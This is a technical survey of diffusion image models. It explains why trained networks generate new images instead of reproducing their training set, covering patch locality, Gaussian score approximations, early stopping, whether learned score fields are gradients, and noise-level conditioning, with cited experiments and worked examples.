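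The size of these pushes also depends on the model. For a model that outputs a weighted sum of F fixed functions and trains on P random draws, it depends on the ratio F/P. If P grows while F stays the same, the randomness averages out and the pushes disappear. They remain when a flexible model trains on comparatively few draws.

Vastola tested the idea with small models of this type. With training points at −1, 0 and 1, the average of 100 models put some probability between the points, and more of it as F/P increased. With four points at the corners of a square, the models filled in either the sides or a cross through the middle, depending on the fixed functions and the square's orientation. So the random targets let the models fill gaps, but the model's structure affects which gaps are filled.

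Sensibly, the theory predicts that a model trained on a single example can only reproduce it, because the training set has no gaps and the target has no randomness. A model is also likely to copy an isolated outlier. But the effect does not always fill gaps. In the simplest version of the theory, the extra noise can lower the probability there because samples pass through more quickly. Vastola's calculations also leave out realistic image networks and much of how they learn.

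In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) tested whether the explanation holds for images. They first measured how random the targets are by comparing individual velocity targets with the exact average over the training set. For a two-dimensional toy data set, the two differed over much of the range of noise levels. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, they pointed in nearly the same direction once σ had fallen to about 4. Even with that much noise, a noised image usually has only one plausible source among the 50,000 training images. Noised photographs almost never fall in the gaps between training examples that matter in two dimensions.

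Bertrand and colleagues then made the targets less random by replacing each noised image's single target with a weighted average over the original image and a random selection of others, up to 1,000 images in all. The models became slightly better at matching test images on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of faces. They should have become worse if random targets were the main source of new images.

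This is strong evidence against Vastola's explanation as the main one for image models, though the test did not remove all the randomness. If thousands of training images could have produced y, a selection of 1,000 gives a good estimate of the average, but if only ten others could have, the selection will usually contain none of them and the target is unchanged. The targets were therefore still random at some noise levels, but for images this range is narrow because the number of plausible sources drops abruptly from many to one.

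## Which distribution's score trained image networks approximate

If random training targets are not the main reason that diffusion models generate new images, something else must stop them from copying, because copying is what their loss rewards. The loss is an average over N training images x₁, …, x_N, so the ideal denoiser is the posterior mean over those images alone:

D(y, σ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

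w_i = exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²) / (sum of the same expression over all N images)

Subtracting y from D and dividing the result by σ² gives the empirical score, which is the exact score of the noised training set. If the training set consists of −1 and +1, D is tanh(y/σ²), the formula given earlier.

### Why the exact minimum only copies

A sampler with the exact score reverses the forward process, so if that process started from N training images, the sampler must end at one of them, each with probability 1/N. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe how this happens during sampling. As the sample gets closer to one training image, that image receives more weight in the score. The score then moves the sample more strongly towards that image, which increases its weight again.

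With images, one training example has nearly all the weight even when the picture is still very noisy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so two unrelated images are typically about 39 apart. If y is a noised version of one of them, the logarithm of the ratio of the original's weight to the other's is, on average, the squared distance between the two images divided by 2σ². At σ = 20 this is about 1.9, so the original has about seven times the weight of another image, which is still a tiny share of the total across 50,000 images. At σ = 4 it is 48, and the original has about 10²¹ times the weight. This fits Bertrand and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10.

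A network that generates new images therefore cannot have reached the minimum of its training loss. It may instead approximate the score of the population from which the training images came. To see how the two scores differ, suppose −1 and +1 are two training examples from a standard Gaussian population. The table gives the ideal estimate of x at y = 0.5.

| σ | Using the training set | Using the population |
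|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

At high noise, the training-set and population estimates are nearly the same. At low noise, the training-set estimate moves to the nearest example, while the population estimate stays close to y. A sampler can return only −1 or +1 if it uses the training-set estimate, but any number if it uses the population estimate.

### Networks trained on separate sets of faces

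Real networks come close to the empirical score when the training set is small. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Consistency in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained U-Nets of three sizes on between 64 and 32,768 CIFAR-10 images. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. They then used a deterministic sampler to turn the same 10,000 noise images into pictures, once with each network and once with the empirical score. For the smallest training sets, the networks' pictures closely matched those from the empirical score.

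For the largest training sets, they did not match, and few pictures closely resembled a training image. Different networks still turned the same noise into nearly the same picture. Zhang and colleagues found this agreement even between convolutional networks and transformers, and concluded that the networks had all learned the score of the underlying population. But the networks had seen the same images, so they could also have learned the same peculiarities of that training set.

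In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues ruled out this possibility by training pairs of U-Nets on sets of CelebA faces with no images in common. They varied the size of each set from 1 to 100,000 images and started both networks' samplers from the same noise.

When trained on up to 100 images, each network reproduced faces from its own training set. With 1,000 images, the samples still resembled particular training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble the images in either set. At that size, each network's denoising error was also the same on training faces and new ones at every noise level.

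The exact empirical scores of two separate training sets would produce different faces, so the two networks must have learned something that does not depend on the particular examples. But their agreement does not show that what they learned is correct, since two networks that returned the same average face for every input would also agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance between training sets, and treat the remaining error, the bias that all such networks share, as a separate question.

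The bias was studied by measuring how a denoiser's output changes when its input changes slightly, which shows which patterns the denoiser keeps and which it suppresses. For photographs, the networks mostly kept ripples that follow the contours of the image or fill its smooth regions.

Ripples that follow an image's contours are known to be almost ideal for artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, and the networks denoised these images almost as well as possible. Other artificial images varied in only a few ways. At low noise, the ideal denoiser for them keeps only those kinds of variation, but the networks also kept some contour-following ripples, which made their estimates worse. The networks' shared bias toward such ripples suits photographs, but where it does not suit the data, two networks can agree on the wrong score.

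### Disagreement close to the images

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with greyscale faces of 80 × 80 pixels and confirmed that the networks agree when they start from pure noise. They then gave both networks 200 lightly noised images and compared the directions in which the networks moved them, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For networks trained on 100,000 images each, the similarity was high at σ = 1 but only 0.55 at σ = 0.001. If each network's correction is a shared part plus an independent error, a similarity of 0.55 means the error is about 90 per cent as large as the shared part.

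The difference also grew during sampling. The two networks' trajectories moved closer together when sampling started from a high noise level and farther apart when it started from a low one.

The networks' outputs looked alike at every noise level, so this disagreement does not mean that they had learned very different things about faces. At σ = 0.001, the noise moves the whole image a distance of only about 0.08, so a tiny error in the output can change the direction of the correction. The networks were also inaccurate at low noise levels. At σ = 0.05 they brought the images hardly any closer to the clean originals, and at lower levels they moved them further away. Networks trained directly on the score also diverged from one another, but less.

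Two networks learn the same score for the large features of a face but not for the finest details. This difference matters little for generating pictures, because the last denoising steps change almost nothing visible. It matters more for uses such as removing small, deliberate changes from an image, which happens entirely at low noise.

Pavlova and Wei also tested directly whether networks pull images towards training images, as the empirical score does. They added noise to an image at σ = 0.1, denoised it, and then did both again. A network trained on ten images returned almost the same picture both times. For its training images, the two outputs were about 0.3 apart, although the noise had moved the image by about 8. New images also ended at a fixed point, but one far from where they had started, presumably a training image. The two outputs of a network trained on 100,000 images differed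 much more, which suggests it had no such fixed points.

### How much a Gaussian explains

The networks' agreement may have a fairly simple cause. At high noise, the exponents in the weights w_i vary little from image to image, so the exponentials are nearly straight lines. Let μ be the average training image and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. The ideal denoiser is then approximately

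D(y, σ) ≈ μ + Σ(y − μ)/σ²

The formula depends on the images only through their mean and covariance. A Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance therefore has almost the same denoiser at high noise. At any noise level, the Gaussian's denoiser starts from the average image and adds part of the difference between y and the average. In a direction where the data have variance λ, it keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the difference. It therefore keeps broad variations in brightness and colour, which have a large variance, and suppresses fine texture until the noise is low.

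Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, compared this Gaussian score with three networks that Karras and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, faces and animals. At noise levels above σ = 1.08, the Gaussian score explained more than 99 per cent of the variance of the learned score. The derivation above justifies the approximation only when σ exceeds the total spread of the data, about 28 for CIFAR-10, but the approximation works at much lower noise.

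The 99 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because at high noise the score (D − y)/σ² consists mostly of −y/σ², a term that every candidate formula includes. At σ = 10, a denoiser that always returned the average image would also explain over 99 per cent.

Replacing the network with the Gaussian during sampling is a better test. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian trajectory stayed close to the network's until σ had fallen from 80 to about 1.9. On the other two data sets, which have larger images, the trajectories separated at about σ = 4.4. Wang and Vastola used the Gaussian formula to jump from σ = 80 to 12.9 on CIFAR-10. This reduced the number of network calls from 35 to 25 and changed the FID only slightly, from 1.96 to 1.93. A jump to σ = 5.3 reduced the calls to 21 but raised the FID to 2.12.

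The empirical score's trajectory followed the network's slightly better than the Gaussian's did at first, but it diverged earlier, at a σ of about 15, and moved much further away. The Gaussian's pictures were also more like the network's than the empirical score's were. They had a similar layout, background and colours, but lacked sharp edges and textures.

This makes the experiment with separate sets of faces less surprising. Two random sets of 100,000 faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so any method that relied only on those would give nearly the same result for both. Wang and Vastola point out that the Gaussian can explain part of the agreement. The two networks also agreed on sharp features that no Gaussian contains, so the rest of the agreement needs another explanation.

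To describe the score at lower noise, Wang and Vastola divided the training images into clusters and gave each cluster its own Gaussian. Using one cluster gives the Gaussian model, and using one per image gives the empirical score. At low noise, the fit to the CIFAR-10 network improved as the number of clusters rose to about 100, then got worse. The network had learned much more than the mean and covariance, but much less than the positions of 50,000 individual images.

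### Denoising one patch at a time

Mixtures of Gaussians describe whole images. Kamb and Ganguli instead asked what the ideal denoiser would be if it had to work like a convolutional network. Such a network calculates each output pixel from a limited window of the input and applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

With these two restrictions, the best estimate of a pixel has the same form as the empirical denoiser, but with patches in place of images. It is an average of the central pixels of all training patches, whatever their position, weighted by how closely each patch resembles the window around the pixel. Different parts of the picture can then converge to patches from different training images, so the sampler produces a mosaic that matches no single training image, although every small part of it resembles some training patch. In practice, convolutional networks can also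 detect the edges of the image, so the full theory matches edge patches only with edge patches.

Kamb and Ganguli generated pictures from the same starting noise with their formula and with trained networks, then compared the results. The table gives the median r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. A ResNet is a stack of convolutional layers with shortcuts between them.

| Data set | ResNet | U-Net |
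|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The formula predicts individual pictures far better than the empirical score does, without any training of its own. But Kamb and Ganguli chose the window size at each noise level to match the networks, so the formula is not entirely independent of them. The window shrinks as the noise falls, and near the end it is less than about five pixels wide. Both the formula and the networks sometimes produced trousers with three legs because, by the time the legs take shape, no window is large enough to cover them all.

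Most modern image networks also have attention layers, which can connect distant parts of an image. For a CIFAR-10 network with attention, the local formula still reached a median r² of about 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the empirical score. In many of its images, the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from the mosaic.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, looked for the same effect in more varied networks. They gave four CIFAR-10 networks (two U-Nets and two transformers) 10,000 noised training images at each of 150 noise levels and compared the outputs with those of the exact empirical denoiser. The outputs were close at low and high noise but differed substantially between σ = 0.3 and σ = 10, where all four networks deviated from the empirical denoiser in much the same way.

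Different test inputs can explain why this result seems to conflict with Wang and Vastola's finding that the empirical score fits worst at low noise. A lightly noised training image has an obvious source, and both the empirical denoiser and a good network return something close to that source. Wang and Vastola instead drew their inputs from pure noise of the given strength, which at low σ is a nearly uniform grey picture. The empirical denoiser replaces this picture with the nearest training image, while a network may leave it almost unchanged. A network can therefore match the empirical score near its training images but differ from it elsewhere, including where a sampler ends up when it generates a new image.

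Niedoba and colleagues also measured which input pixels affect an output pixel. Half of a U-Net's sensitivity lay within a 13 × 13 pixel window at σ = 30 and a 3 × 3 pixel window at σ = 0.03. By contrast, the empirical denoiser's weights depend on the distance between whole images, and therefore on every pixel.

They then built a denoiser from patches, without training a network. For each patch of y, it averages the training patches from the same position, weighted by their similarity to that patch, and combines the overlapping results into one image. On CIFAR-10, its samples had an average similarity of 0.55 to the networks' samples, as measured by an embedding model for detecting copied images, compared with 0.34 for both the empirical denoiser and the Gaussian. But the patch denoiser's samples had visible flaws, because its errors in the middle of the process accumulated. Denoising by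 patches therefore explains much of what the networks do, but not all of their image quality.

### Architecture or the statistics of photographs

Researchers disagree about why the networks work locally. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to the architecture, since a convolutional layer uses only a small window of its input. This is hard to reconcile with Niedoba and colleagues' finding that the transformers they tested made the same kind of errors, even though attention layers can use the whole image from the start. The U-Nets trained on small datasets also reproduced entire faces, which would be impossible if their windows were always small, so their architecture may favour local solutions but does not force them.

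Trained denoisers may rely on small patches because nearby pixels in photographs usually have similar values, which makes a pixel's neighbours the most useful evidence for estimating it. The Gaussian denoiser is calculated from only the mean and covariance of the training images, with no assumption about windows, but for photographs each of its output pixels still depends mostly on a small region of the input. Lukoianov and colleagues used this to calculate the shape of the patches from the covariance of the training images.

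Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, put these theories into a common form. Each output pixel gets its own set of weights on the training images, proportional to

exp(−[q₁(y₁ − x₁)² + … + q_D(y_D − x_D)²]/2σ²)

The numbers q₁ to q_D determine how much each input pixel matters. The formula gives the empirical denoiser if they are all 1, and a patch denoiser if they are 1 inside a window and 0 outside. The older theories differ mainly in how they choose the window and whether patches may come from other positions.

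A window with a sharp edge oddly gives full weight to a pixel just inside it and none to the neighbouring pixel just outside. Niedoba and colleagues therefore let the q's take any non-negative value and adjusted them to match a trained CIFAR-10 network. This reduced the error of all three existing methods, most at intermediate noise. For the windows from Lukoianov and colleagues, the adjusted q's looked more like the smooth filter of the Gaussian denoiser from which those windows came.

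That supports the explanation based on the data, but only indirectly. The adjusted q's come from the network's own outputs, so they describe what the network does without explaining why. A direct test would be to train the same network on images in which distant pixels are strongly related. The windows should grow to include those pixels if the data determine their size, and stay much the same if the architecture does.

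### Smoother weights

Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, attribute the generation of new images to the smoothness of the learned score, without reference to patches. At low noise, the weights in the empirical score switch abruptly from one training image to another as the noisy image y changes. A network with limited capacity learns a smoother function, in which several neighbouring training images keep some influence.

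A temperature T sets the amount of smoothing. In the simplest form, 2Tσ² replaces 2σ² in the weights. For the two-point data at y = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the usual estimate is 0.96. With T = 4 it drops to 0.46, close to 0.40, which would be ideal for a Gaussian population.

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of nearby inputs on either side of the boundary between two training images. They applied one sampling step to both and measured how far apart the results were. At low noise, a step using the empirical score pushed the inputs strongly apart. A step using a trained network pushed them apart much less, similar to a step using the empirical score at a raised temperature.

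However, this experiment used a small set of 1,000 pet cats and 200 caracals, which are wild cats with long ears, and an ordinary network trained on that set only reproduced its training images. A network can therefore be much smoother than the empirical score and still copy. When Zhou and colleagues built a higher temperature into the training target, the network produced new animals, including a grey one with a caracal's face and short ears. But this network also did not take the noise level as an input, and removing that input reduced copying on its own, so the temperature was not the only difference.

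Too much averaging of whole images can easily degrade the results. On CIFAR-10, strong smoothing over the 100 nearest training images raised the FID to 50.8, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary network. When an image-recognition network chose the neighbours instead, the FID was 8.0. Zhou and colleagues see this as further support for their theory, since the recognition network finds images that can be blended with less loss of quality. But ordinary networks produce sharp images without such a list of neighbours.

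Smoothing and locality also make different predictions about a single image. If a network blends whole training images, changing one corner of y changes their weights and therefore the entire output, whereas if it blends patches, the opposite corner stays the same. The sensitivity measurements by Niedoba and colleagues favour patches, at least at low noise. Patch weights could also be smoothed, so the two ideas are compatible, but smoothing whole-image weights with a single temperature is probably not enough to explain the measurements.

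### What networks learn before they start to copy

Another explanation is that a network may be capable of reaching the empirical score but stop training long before it does. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, consider this the main reason that large models do not copy their training images. They cite two 2025 studies, by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, which found that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set. With hundreds of millions of images, copying would begin only after more steps than anyone trains for.

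Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Training on more images delayed copying, as expected, and improved the best results networks reached before copying began. Larger networks started copying sooner but produced better images before then. Limited capacity can therefore delay copying, but it does not explain the quality of the new images.

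Early stopping explains why a network has not learned the empirical score, but not what it has learned instead. A network trained for only ten steps would also not copy its training images, but it would produce only noise. Marion and Wu argue that research should now focus on what networks learn instead of the empirical score.

In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on real images and on samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network denoised both equally well, so it was not yet using anything about real images beyond their mean and covariance. After that, it denoised the real images better. The result was the same for images of faces.

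They also proved a version of this for a very simple denoiser that has to find one special direction in d-dimensional data and is trained on a new example at every step. If the data have an unusual variance in that direction, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d. If only the fourth-order statistics are unusual, it grows at least as fast as d³. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the first case needs about a thousand examples and the second at least a billion.

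Real images are probably easier than the second case. Bardone and colleagues proved that the number is again proportional to d if the two kinds of structure are related, so that finding one helps find the other. In photographs, for instance, the pairwise correlations might indicate where to look for edges.

This order of learning fits the Gaussian results. Wang and Vastola also followed networks through training and saw that, at lower noise levels, the learned score first approached the Gaussian score and then moved away from it. If training on a small set of images continues long enough, the network then learns the individual images.

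The explanations make different predictions, some of which the experiments above already test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A network with small windows never copies whole images, however long it trains | Local formula predicts convolutional networks well, but U-Nets copy small training sets |
| Data statistics | Different architectures learn similar windows, which change with the data | Transformers and U-Nets make similar errors; a test with different kinds of data is missing |
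| Smoothing | New images blend near neighbours, and isolated images are at risk of copying | Raising the temperature reduces copying, but a smoother network can still copy |
| Early stopping | Copying starts eventually, and later for larger training sets | Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree |

No single explanation accounts for all the results. Early stopping best explains why large models don't copy their training images. The statistics of photographs, and to a lesser extent the architecture, best explain why very different networks generate similar images before they start copying.

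### Population, training set or neither

Saying that a network "learned the score" is incomplete without a distribution and a noise level. A network trained for a long time on a few hundred images approximates the score of its training set. For a network trained on many images, the choice of distribution makes little difference at high noise, where the scores of the training set, the population and a matching Gaussian are nearly the same.

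In the middle range of noise levels, roughly σ = 0.3 to 10 for CIFAR-10, networks clearly depart from the training set's score. It is hard to tell whether they have learned the population's score instead, because nobody knows that score for photographs. Agreement between networks cannot establish that they have, because they share biases. Equal errors on training and test images only show that a network treats both alike.

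Comparing generated images with test images does not show which distribution's score a network approximates either. Marion and Wu measured the FID of their samples against both training and test images, and the two values stayed almost equal even after the network had begun to copy training images. A large enough training set has nearly the same overall statistics as the population it was drawn from, so a network that reproduces the training set scores well on both.

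On Kadkhodaie and colleagues' artificial images, whose population distribution is known, networks came close to the correct score for one kind of data and made systematic errors on another. For photographs, the most cautious description is that a well-trained network approximates the population's score with a bias towards local structure, and becomes unreliable at the lowest noise levels. Its output is therefore not exactly the score of either the population or the training set. It may not be the exact score of any distribution, because a score is a gradient and the network's output need not be one.

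## Whether the learned field is a gradient and needs the noise level

True scores are gradients, and the scores at different noise levels must be consistent with each other because they all describe the same data with different amounts of noise. The function that exactly minimizes the training loss has both properties, but an ordinary network can output fields that lack them both.

### A field that rotates

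If the log density is the height of a landscape, the score is the slope at each point. Adding up the slope along a path gives the net change in height, which physicists call work. On a closed loop the total is zero because the path ends at the height where it began.

Suppose that two-dimensional noised data have a standard Gaussian distribution. The score at (y₁, y₂) is (−y₁, −y₂), which points to the centre. Adding the rotation (−y₂, y₁) gives the field

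S(y) = (−y₁ − y₂, y₁ − y₂)

On an anticlockwise lap around the circle of radius 1, the inward part of the field is perpendicular to the path and adds nothing to the line integral. The rotating part points along the path with length 1, so the integral is 2π, about 6.28. If the field were the gradient of a log density, that log density would have to rise by 6.28 on every lap and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

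The usual test of whether a network's output is a gradient is to check whether its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, is symmetric. A gradient's Jacobian must be symmetric because it contains the second derivatives of one function. In the example, the Jacobian is not symmetric, because raising y₂ changes the first output by −1 per unit while raising y₁ changes the second output by +1. An ideal denoiser's Jacobian is the covariance matrix of x given y, divided by σ². This matrix is symmetric because the covariance of two pixels does not depend on their order.

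### Rotation in trained networks

Wenliang and Moran (2023), in *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing*, applied the test to a U-Net trained on MNIST digits. They computed the Jacobian at 128 generated images for each of five noise levels, from σ ≈ 0.04 to 0.77, and split each one into pairs of input and output directions. If the Jacobian is symmetric, the two directions in each pair are the same or opposite.

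The pairs matched closely for fine background patterns, which do not belong in a picture of a digit, but not for changes to the strokes. In one example, an input change shaped like the outline of a 5 produced an output change that looked like a 6. The network's field is therefore close to a gradient where it removes obvious noise, but it has a rotational component along changes between plausible digits. The output responds only weakly to changes in the strokes, so even a small asymmetry can cause a large mismatch.

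Thornton, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the difference between the Jacobian and its transpose for a network trained on animal faces. The field was approximately a gradient except near zero noise. They did not divide the difference by the size of the Jacobian, which grows as the noise falls, so part of the larger difference near zero noise may come from scale alone.

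### Building a network that cannot rotate

A network can output a single number for each image, called an energy, and use its negative gradient as the score. The score is then always a gradient, and the negative energy gives the log density up to a constant. A user can then compare the probabilities of two noised images, or combine several models and correct the samples with Monte Carlo methods that need such comparisons.

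The restriction can also make a network fit the data less well. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, compared restricted and unrestricted networks with the same number of parameters on two-dimensional data. The unrestricted networks had a lower negative log-likelihood, 5.02 against 5.24 on eight Gaussian clusters and 5.11 against 5.61 on spirals. But of two hand-made fields with the same average error, the rotating one needed more sampling steps. Chao and colleagues therefore kept the unrestricted network and added a penalty on asymmetry.

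Thornton and colleagues found that training an energy function was unstable, so they instead fitted its gradient to the output of an ordinary trained network. Their models had better FIDs than earlier energy-based diffusion models.

### When rotation does no harm

Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, argue that checking whether the learned field is a gradient is the wrong way to test whether it samples correctly. They write the field as the true score plus an error, and derive which errors leave the generated distribution unchanged.

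In McAllester's comparison with perfume in a room, r gives every molecule an extra velocity. The concentration at a point stays the same if as much perfume flows in as flows out. The flow is p·r, the density times the velocity, so its net outflow must be zero everywhere. Dividing this condition by p gives

div r + r · ∇log p = 0

where div r, the divergence, is ∂r₁/∂y₁ + … + ∂r_D/∂y_D. The rotation in the Gaussian example satisfies the condition. Its divergence is zero, and it moves samples along circles of equal density, at right angles to the score.

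Some rotations change the distribution. For example, if the two variances are 4 and 1, the lines of equal density are ellipses, and the same circular motion carries samples across them. The field (−4y₂, y₁) follows the ellipses and leaves the distribution unchanged.

Horvat and Pfister prove that any field with a finite average square splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder. Sampling is exact if and only if the gradient part is the true score, whatever the remainder is. The learned field therefore doesn't have to be a gradient for sampling to be exact, and being a gradient isn't enough. For example, a field that is zero everywhere is a gradient, but if the forward process only adds noise, a deterministic sampler that follows this field leaves each sample at its starting point.

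The average squared error splits in the same way, into the error of the gradient part plus the average of ‖r‖². Some of a network's score error may therefore have no effect on its samples. This is also why Thornton and colleagues' method can work. Fitting the closest gradient removes the harmless remainder r and keeps the part that determines the samples.

The condition involves the true score, so nobody can check it for photographs. Wenliang and Moran's results suggest that the rotation mostly keeps images among plausible digits, but it could still change how often each digit appears. Even a harmless remainder changes individual trajectories, so a random sampler that uses it no longer reproduces Anderson's exact reversal.

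Rotation can also matter when the network is used for something other than sampling. Horvat and Pfister tried to count the directions in which data vary by measuring how small neighbourhoods shrink during sampling. For a two-dimensional Gaussian placed in five dimensions, a network restricted to gradients gave the correct answer of two, but an unrestricted network did not. The three directions in which the data did not vary should have kept shrinking, but with the unrestricted network none of the five did. A penalty on asymmetry did not solve the problem.

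### One noised density determines the next

Adding more noise to data with a known distribution gives a distribution that can be calculated. The score at one noise level therefore determines the score at every higher level. If the forward process only adds noise, and v = σ² is the noise variance, the condition is

∂S/∂v = ½ ∇(div S + ‖S‖²)

The left-hand side is the change in the score as the noise increases, and the right-hand side depends only on the score at the current noise level. The equation follows from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes under random motion. *Score Shocks* (2026) points out that, after rescaling, the score equation is the Burgers equation from fluid dynamics.

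Fields at different noise levels can all be gradients and still not be the scores of any single data distribution. *Tempering Does Not Commute with Diffusion* (2026) analyses multiplying every score by the same constant, a simple way to concentrate samples where the density is high. For standard Gaussian data, the score is −y/(1 + σ²). Doubling it gives −2y at σ = 0, the score of a Gaussian with variance 0.5. Adding noise with σ = 1 should raise that variance to 1.5, but the doubled score at σ = 1 is −y, the score of a Gaussian with variance 1.

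Scores learned by denoising score matching also violate the equation, according to *PyTorch Implementation of FP-Diffusion*, the code release for a 2023 paper. The paper proves that satisfying the equation improves the likelihood and brings the field closer to a gradient, and its training loss includes a penalty on violations.

Niemann, Martínez Muñoz and Suárez Gonzalez (2026), in *An Analysis of Regularization and Fokker-Planck Residuals in Diffusion Models*, tested whether the equation itself explains the benefit. They judged the results by FID, which passes real and generated images through a recognition network and fits a Gaussian to each set of internal features. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂,

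FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

On MNIST, the penalty on violations lowered the average FID over 20 training runs from 20.32 to 16.25 and doubled the training time. These FIDs use features from a digit classifier, so they are not comparable with FIDs for photographs. A much simpler penalty on the size of the score gave 17.50 and took almost no extra time. A strong penalty on violations also left worse violations than a moderate one. Niemann and colleagues conclude that the benefit probably comes from general smoothing. The improvement is uncertain, though, because results varied widely between runs, by ±11.41 without a penalty.

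Another approach uses the martingale property from stochastic localisation, which means that the expected value of the next clean-data estimate equals the current one. *Consistent Diffusion Models* (2023) trains the network to satisfy this property along trajectories the model generates. Unlike the standard loss, this loss covers noised samples that the sampler reaches after earlier errors.

Violations matter most when people use the same network in more than one way. Deveney's *Closing the ODE-SDE gap in score-based diffusion models* describes an upper bound on the distance between the distributions that the deterministic and random samplers produce, and this bound depends on the size of the violation. For molecules, the learned energy at the lowest noise level can also supply the forces in a physical simulation. *Spatiotemporal Energy Consistency Enables Reliable Coarse-Grained Molecular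 Dynamics from Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which reverse diffusion produced accurate samples, but a simulation with the same energy settled into a substantially different distribution, mainly because of violations at low noise. In *Consistent Sampling and Simulation* (2025), penalizing violations brought the two distributions closer, although other sources of error may remain.

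A trained network gives an approximate score at each noise level, but these scores need not belong to one distribution, so the distribution the model represents depends partly on the sampler.

### Inferring the noise level from the image

The score view also seems to require that the network receive σ, since the correct score for the same y changes with the noise level. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this input from a range of models in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, and most still worked.

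The noise level, σ, can be estimated from a noised image because the image contains thousands of independent noise values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the average of their squares is typically within a few per cent of σ². If the clean image were known, σ could be estimated from a single noised copy with a typical error of 1.3 per cent. In practice the clean image is unknown, but neighbouring pixels in smooth regions of a photograph have similar values before noise is added, so most of the difference between them afterwards is noise. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026) notes that older methods estimated noise from such regions.

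A network trained with squared error but not given σ learns the average of the ideal outputs for each noise level, weighted by the level's probability given y. In the two-point data set, suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. At y = 0.5, the ideal estimates of x are 0.96 and 0.06, and the lower noise level has probability 0.66. The network should therefore output about 0.66, which is wrong for both levels. With thousands of dimensions, nearly all the probability falls on a narrow range of levels, so the average is close to the output of a network that is given σ.

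Sun and colleagues estimate the error from omitting the noise level in flow matching with a single data point. The average squared difference between the targets with and without the noise level is about ½(1 + the variance of a pixel), however many dimensions there are. The target's squared length grows with the number of dimensions, so the relative error shrinks. On real images, the relative error was about one part in a thousand.

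Small errors can still grow during sampling. Sun and colleagues bound the final error by adding up the errors from all steps, each multiplied by how much later steps can magnify it. The bound depends only on the data and the sampling formula, so they could calculate it without training a network. For DDIM, the deterministic sampler from *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than for the other methods.

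The experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with this prediction.

| Model | Sampler | Network calls | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichol and Dhariwal | Random | 500 | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| DDIM | Deterministic | 100 | 3.99 | 40.90 |
| DDIM | Random | 100 | 8.07 | 10.85 |
| Karras and colleagues | Deterministic | 35 | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| Flow matching | Deterministic | 100 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
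| Sun and colleagues' own model | Deterministic | 35 | 2.04 | 2.23 |

Most models became somewhat worse, flow matching improved slightly with this sampler, and only deterministic DDIM failed. The last model is a version of Karras and colleagues' design, which multiplies the network's raw output by a factor that depends on σ. Sun and colleagues fixed this factor at 1 so that the network would not have to compensate for it. Their version's FID of 2.23 without the noise level is close to the 1.97 that Karras and colleagues reported with it. The sampler still follows a fixed noise schedule in all these tests, so only the network works without σ.

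### Why deterministic noise prediction failed

A data set with a single image x helps to explain the failure. Suppose the schedule has reached σ = 10, but the sample y contains noise with σ = 10.1. An ordinary noise predictor receives σ = 10 and computes (y − x)/10, which is 1 per cent larger than the true ε. The deterministic sampler therefore removes slightly more noise than scheduled, so none remains at the end.

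Without σ as an input, the ideal network infers σ = 10.1 from y and outputs the correct ε. The sampler removes only the scheduled amount, so noise with σ = 0.1 remains in the finished image. A clean-data predictor avoids this problem because the sampler calculates the remaining noise from y. A random sampler also corrects the excess because it removes old noise twice as fast and replaces part of it with fresh noise of the scheduled size. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that DDIM improved steadily as they added more fresh noise during sampling.

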